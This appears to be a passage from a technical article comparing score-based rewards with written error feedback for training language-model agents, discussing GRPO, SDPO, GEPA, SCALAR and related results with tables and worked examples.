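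The explanations weren't always correct either. In the sample that begins by stacking a on b, the model answer ends with a supposedly correct plan: pick up a, stack it on b, pick up b, stack it on c. VAL would reject this plan at the third action, because a is on top of b. If the training data contained many such mistakes, the model would have learned some wrong remedies.

The paper describes its test domains as unseen, but its sample training prompts come from Blocksworld, which is one of them. This matters because a model can learn to plan in familiar domains without learning to plan in general. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a small model trained on 40,000 examples from ten domains wrote valid plans for 82.9% of problems in those domains and for none in two new ones. Further training with VAL's verdict as a reward reached its best result in half as many passes through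 the data as ordinary training, but didn't help in the new domains. The study didn't test whether explanations of failure would have helped.

### How a score assigns credit

A score for the whole attempt doesn't identify which step caused a failure, but a model can partly infer this by comparing attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on a reward, does this. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage:

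Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so training makes them all more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the apple task. All four begin with go_to(fridge). One then opens the fridge and succeeds, and the other three try to take the apple and fail. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each.

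| Step | Sum of advantages | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| go_to(fridge), in all four attempts | 0.75 − 3 · 0.25 = 0 | none |
| open(fridge) as the second step | 0.75 | more likely |
| take(apple, fridge) as the second step | −3 · 0.25 = −0.75 | less likely |

GRPO finds the right step here without an explanation because the attempts differ at one point and one of them succeeds. In a 50-step task, the attempts may differ in dozens of ways. A failed attempt may contain 49 good steps, and training makes all of them less likely. The model needs many more attempts before these mistaken penalties average out.

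If all the attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is common on hard tasks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

Some methods use the same reward to assign credit to individual steps. They train a second network, called a critic, to predict the future reward from each state, and a step gets credit for raising that prediction. Opening the fridge could earn credit before the agent touches the apple, but the critic first has to learn from successful attempts that an open fridge makes reward more likely.

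### Turning an error message into credit for each token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use error messages to assign credit even when every attempt fails. Their method, SDPO, uses the same model as student and teacher. The student writes an answer. The teacher then receives the feedback as well as the question, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The advantage of a token is

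A = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

A token has a negative advantage if the feedback makes it less likely. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student later avoids the error without seeing the feedback.

In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differ from Qwen3-8B's at the end of the range but are similar for most of the answer. In the apple task, the hope is that "is_open(fridge) is false" would make the early take action less likely without affecting go_to(fridge).

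The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback was like a coding website's and could include the type of error, the line and the input that caused it. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

The teacher could also see a correct answer if the student had solved the same problem in another attempt. Hübotter and colleagues tested each kind of feedback separately.

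| What the teacher saw | Problems solved after 60 training steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9 |
| A correct answer from another attempt | 42.6 |
| Error output and a correct answer | 48.3 |
| The same, plus the failed attempt | 44.5 |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's final result of 41.2%, although GRPO had trained for longer. Adding them to correct answers raised the result by 5.7 points. In the paper's standard prompt, the teacher sees the error only when every attempt at a problem failed, which is when GRPO learns nothing. Error messages therefore seem to have helped most on problems where a score gave no guidance.

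SDPO's lead over GRPO doesn't come entirely from error messages. SDPO also did better on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% compared with GRPO's 66.6%. The only feedback in those tasks was a score, and the teacher learned from the student's correct answers. On tool use alone, which is closest to an agent's work, SDPO led by 68.5% to 67.7% with Qwen3-8B but trailed by 62.1% to 65.0% with Olmo3-7B.

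In another test, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer had the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO on the programming problems, but the full version did better. Both the extra information and the token-level credit seem to have helped.

A model has to understand the feedback to learn from it. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse. Combining the two methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

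The clearest advantage over a binary reward was on very hard problems, where the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. The researchers trained the model on one such problem at a time. Repeated sampling needed three times as many attempts to have the same chance of finding a solution. An ordinary conversation, which kept earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt instead of storing the feedback in the model's weights, also needed about three times as many.

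### Rewriting the prompt: GEPA

A system can also learn from error text without changing the model's weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, point out that an evaluator often produces useful text, such as a compiler error, before it reduces the result to a number. Their method uses this text to improve the prompt:

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's work, the scores and any feedback.
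2. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. It tests the surviving prompts on a larger set of tasks and chooses one to improve next.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
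|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

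GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with far fewer attempts. On the sixth, AIME, GRPO led by six points, or about two of the 30 problems.

The methods in this comparison differ in what they update as well as in the feedback they use, since GEPA edits a prompt and GRPO adjusts weights. A few sentences of instructions may teach a model to search for a missing document faster than weight updates would, whatever signal guides the edits. Testing a version of GEPA that received only the scores would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons don't include one.

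Tests with GPT-4.1 mini suggest that GEPA's gains depend on something in its design besides written feedback. GEPA raised the average score over the six tasks from 53.0 with the original prompts to 65.2. TextGrad and Trace, which also revise prompts using written feedback, reached 59.1 and 56.3. MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples that score well, reached 58.7.

GEPA's results depend partly on how it uses scores. It uses error text to revise prompts and scores to decide which revisions to keep. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task, even if its average is low, and chooses among these prompts for the next revision. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the prompt with the highest average was always revised using the same error text. GEPA also uses most of its attempts to score prompts and only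 79 to 737 per task to learn from feedback.

### SCALAR: correcting preconditions from experience

In some environments, nobody has written down the preconditions, and failures come without an explanation. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *SCALAR* that an agent can still learn preconditions by examining its own successful attempts. They tested the system mainly in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools.

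A language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills with preconditions, effects and rewards. A planner puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a network to carry out each one. After a skill's first successes, the language model compares the proposed preconditions with what happened and corrects them. If the skill's description changes, its training starts again. If a skill never becomes reliable enough, the language model examines the failures instead.

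This uses the same logic as the counting example. If an action succeeds while a fact is false, that fact can't be a precondition. But a skill consists of many actions, so the agent may have made the fact true along the way. For example, if a pickaxe needs three pieces of iron, an agent that starts with two may occasionally find a third nearby and succeed. From the starting state alone, two pieces would appear to be enough, so SCALAR records the whole attempt.

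The language model first proposed collecting 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Without the corrections, the share of attempts that found a diamond fell from 88.2% to 67.3%, and success at growing and eating a plant fell from 90.7% to zero. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime, which isn't in the manual.

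Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training. The table shows the percentage of attempts that found a diamond. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses only the reward.

| Change | PPO | SCALAR, old preconditions | SCALAR, corrected preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1 | 5.4 | 86.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8 | 61.0 | 81.8 |
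| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8 | 0.7 | 86.7 |

A wrong precondition can be worse than none. When the crafting table needed more wood, SCALAR with its old preconditions almost always failed, while PPO was hardly affected. Correcting the preconditions brought SCALAR's success rate nearly back to normal. The sword's recipe made little difference to SCALAR because finding a diamond doesn't require a sword.

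The comparison with PPO doesn't measure the value of preconditions alone, because SCALAR also had the manual and a language model to divide the task into skills. The comparison between old and corrected preconditions isolates the effect of the preconditions much better.

SCALAR still needs rewards for anything its predicates leave out. The predicate has(iron), for example, doesn't include the agent's health or the position of enemies, so an agent could satisfy it by rushing to the ore and ending up nearly dead beside a monster. SCALAR lets the rewards from later skills affect the training of earlier ones. If rushing to the iron makes the next skill fail, the agent learns to take more care.

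In the full version of Craftax, the reward-only methods entered the dungeon, an intermediate goal, in 77% to 97% of attempts, compared with 58% for SCALAR. They received rewards for every achievement, including fighting, and this helped them survive. SCALAR skipped the fights because they weren't preconditions for entering. However, it reached the Gnomish Mines, which come later, in 9.1% of attempts, while the other methods never did.

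### The case for scores

Scoring doesn't require a list of preconditions or a vocabulary for describing failures. SCALAR needs both, since someone has to define the predicates before the language model can use them. A test suite or a stopwatch can score a program without identifying what is wrong with it. Using a score saves less work in symbolic planning, where VAL has to find the diagnosis anyway.

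Scores are also easier to compare than explanations, which have no obvious order. A training method can average scores over thousands of attempts and use them to choose the better of two prompts, as GEPA does. An explanation can also mislead a model that misreads it. Hübotter and colleagues note that GRPO's advantages are unbiased estimates of how to increase the reward, while SDPO's depend on how the model interprets the feedback. This may be why adding GRPO helped their smallest model.

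When a program can score answers with little computation, generating many and keeping the best may work better than either kind of training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested this on GPU kernels, small programs whose speed is easy to measure. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, had already been trained on similar tasks. The table shows how often one of its answers was both correct and faster than the standard version, with and without a little further training on the test tasks.

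| Further training | Correct and faster (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| On the measured speed | 30.6 |
| Self-distillation without execution feedback | 30.4 |
| Self-distillation with execution feedback | 26.3 |

No further training helped here, including training with execution feedback, but the main comparison covered only five tasks. Barnes suggests that training on the measured speed made the model repeat mediocre solutions it had found early. Without further training, at least one of 64 answers was correct and faster on 18 of 20 tasks.

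A formal description of a domain can also supply both kinds of signal. In *Self-CriTeach*, a language model writes planning domains for robot tasks. The system uses these domains to generate problems with solutions and to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.
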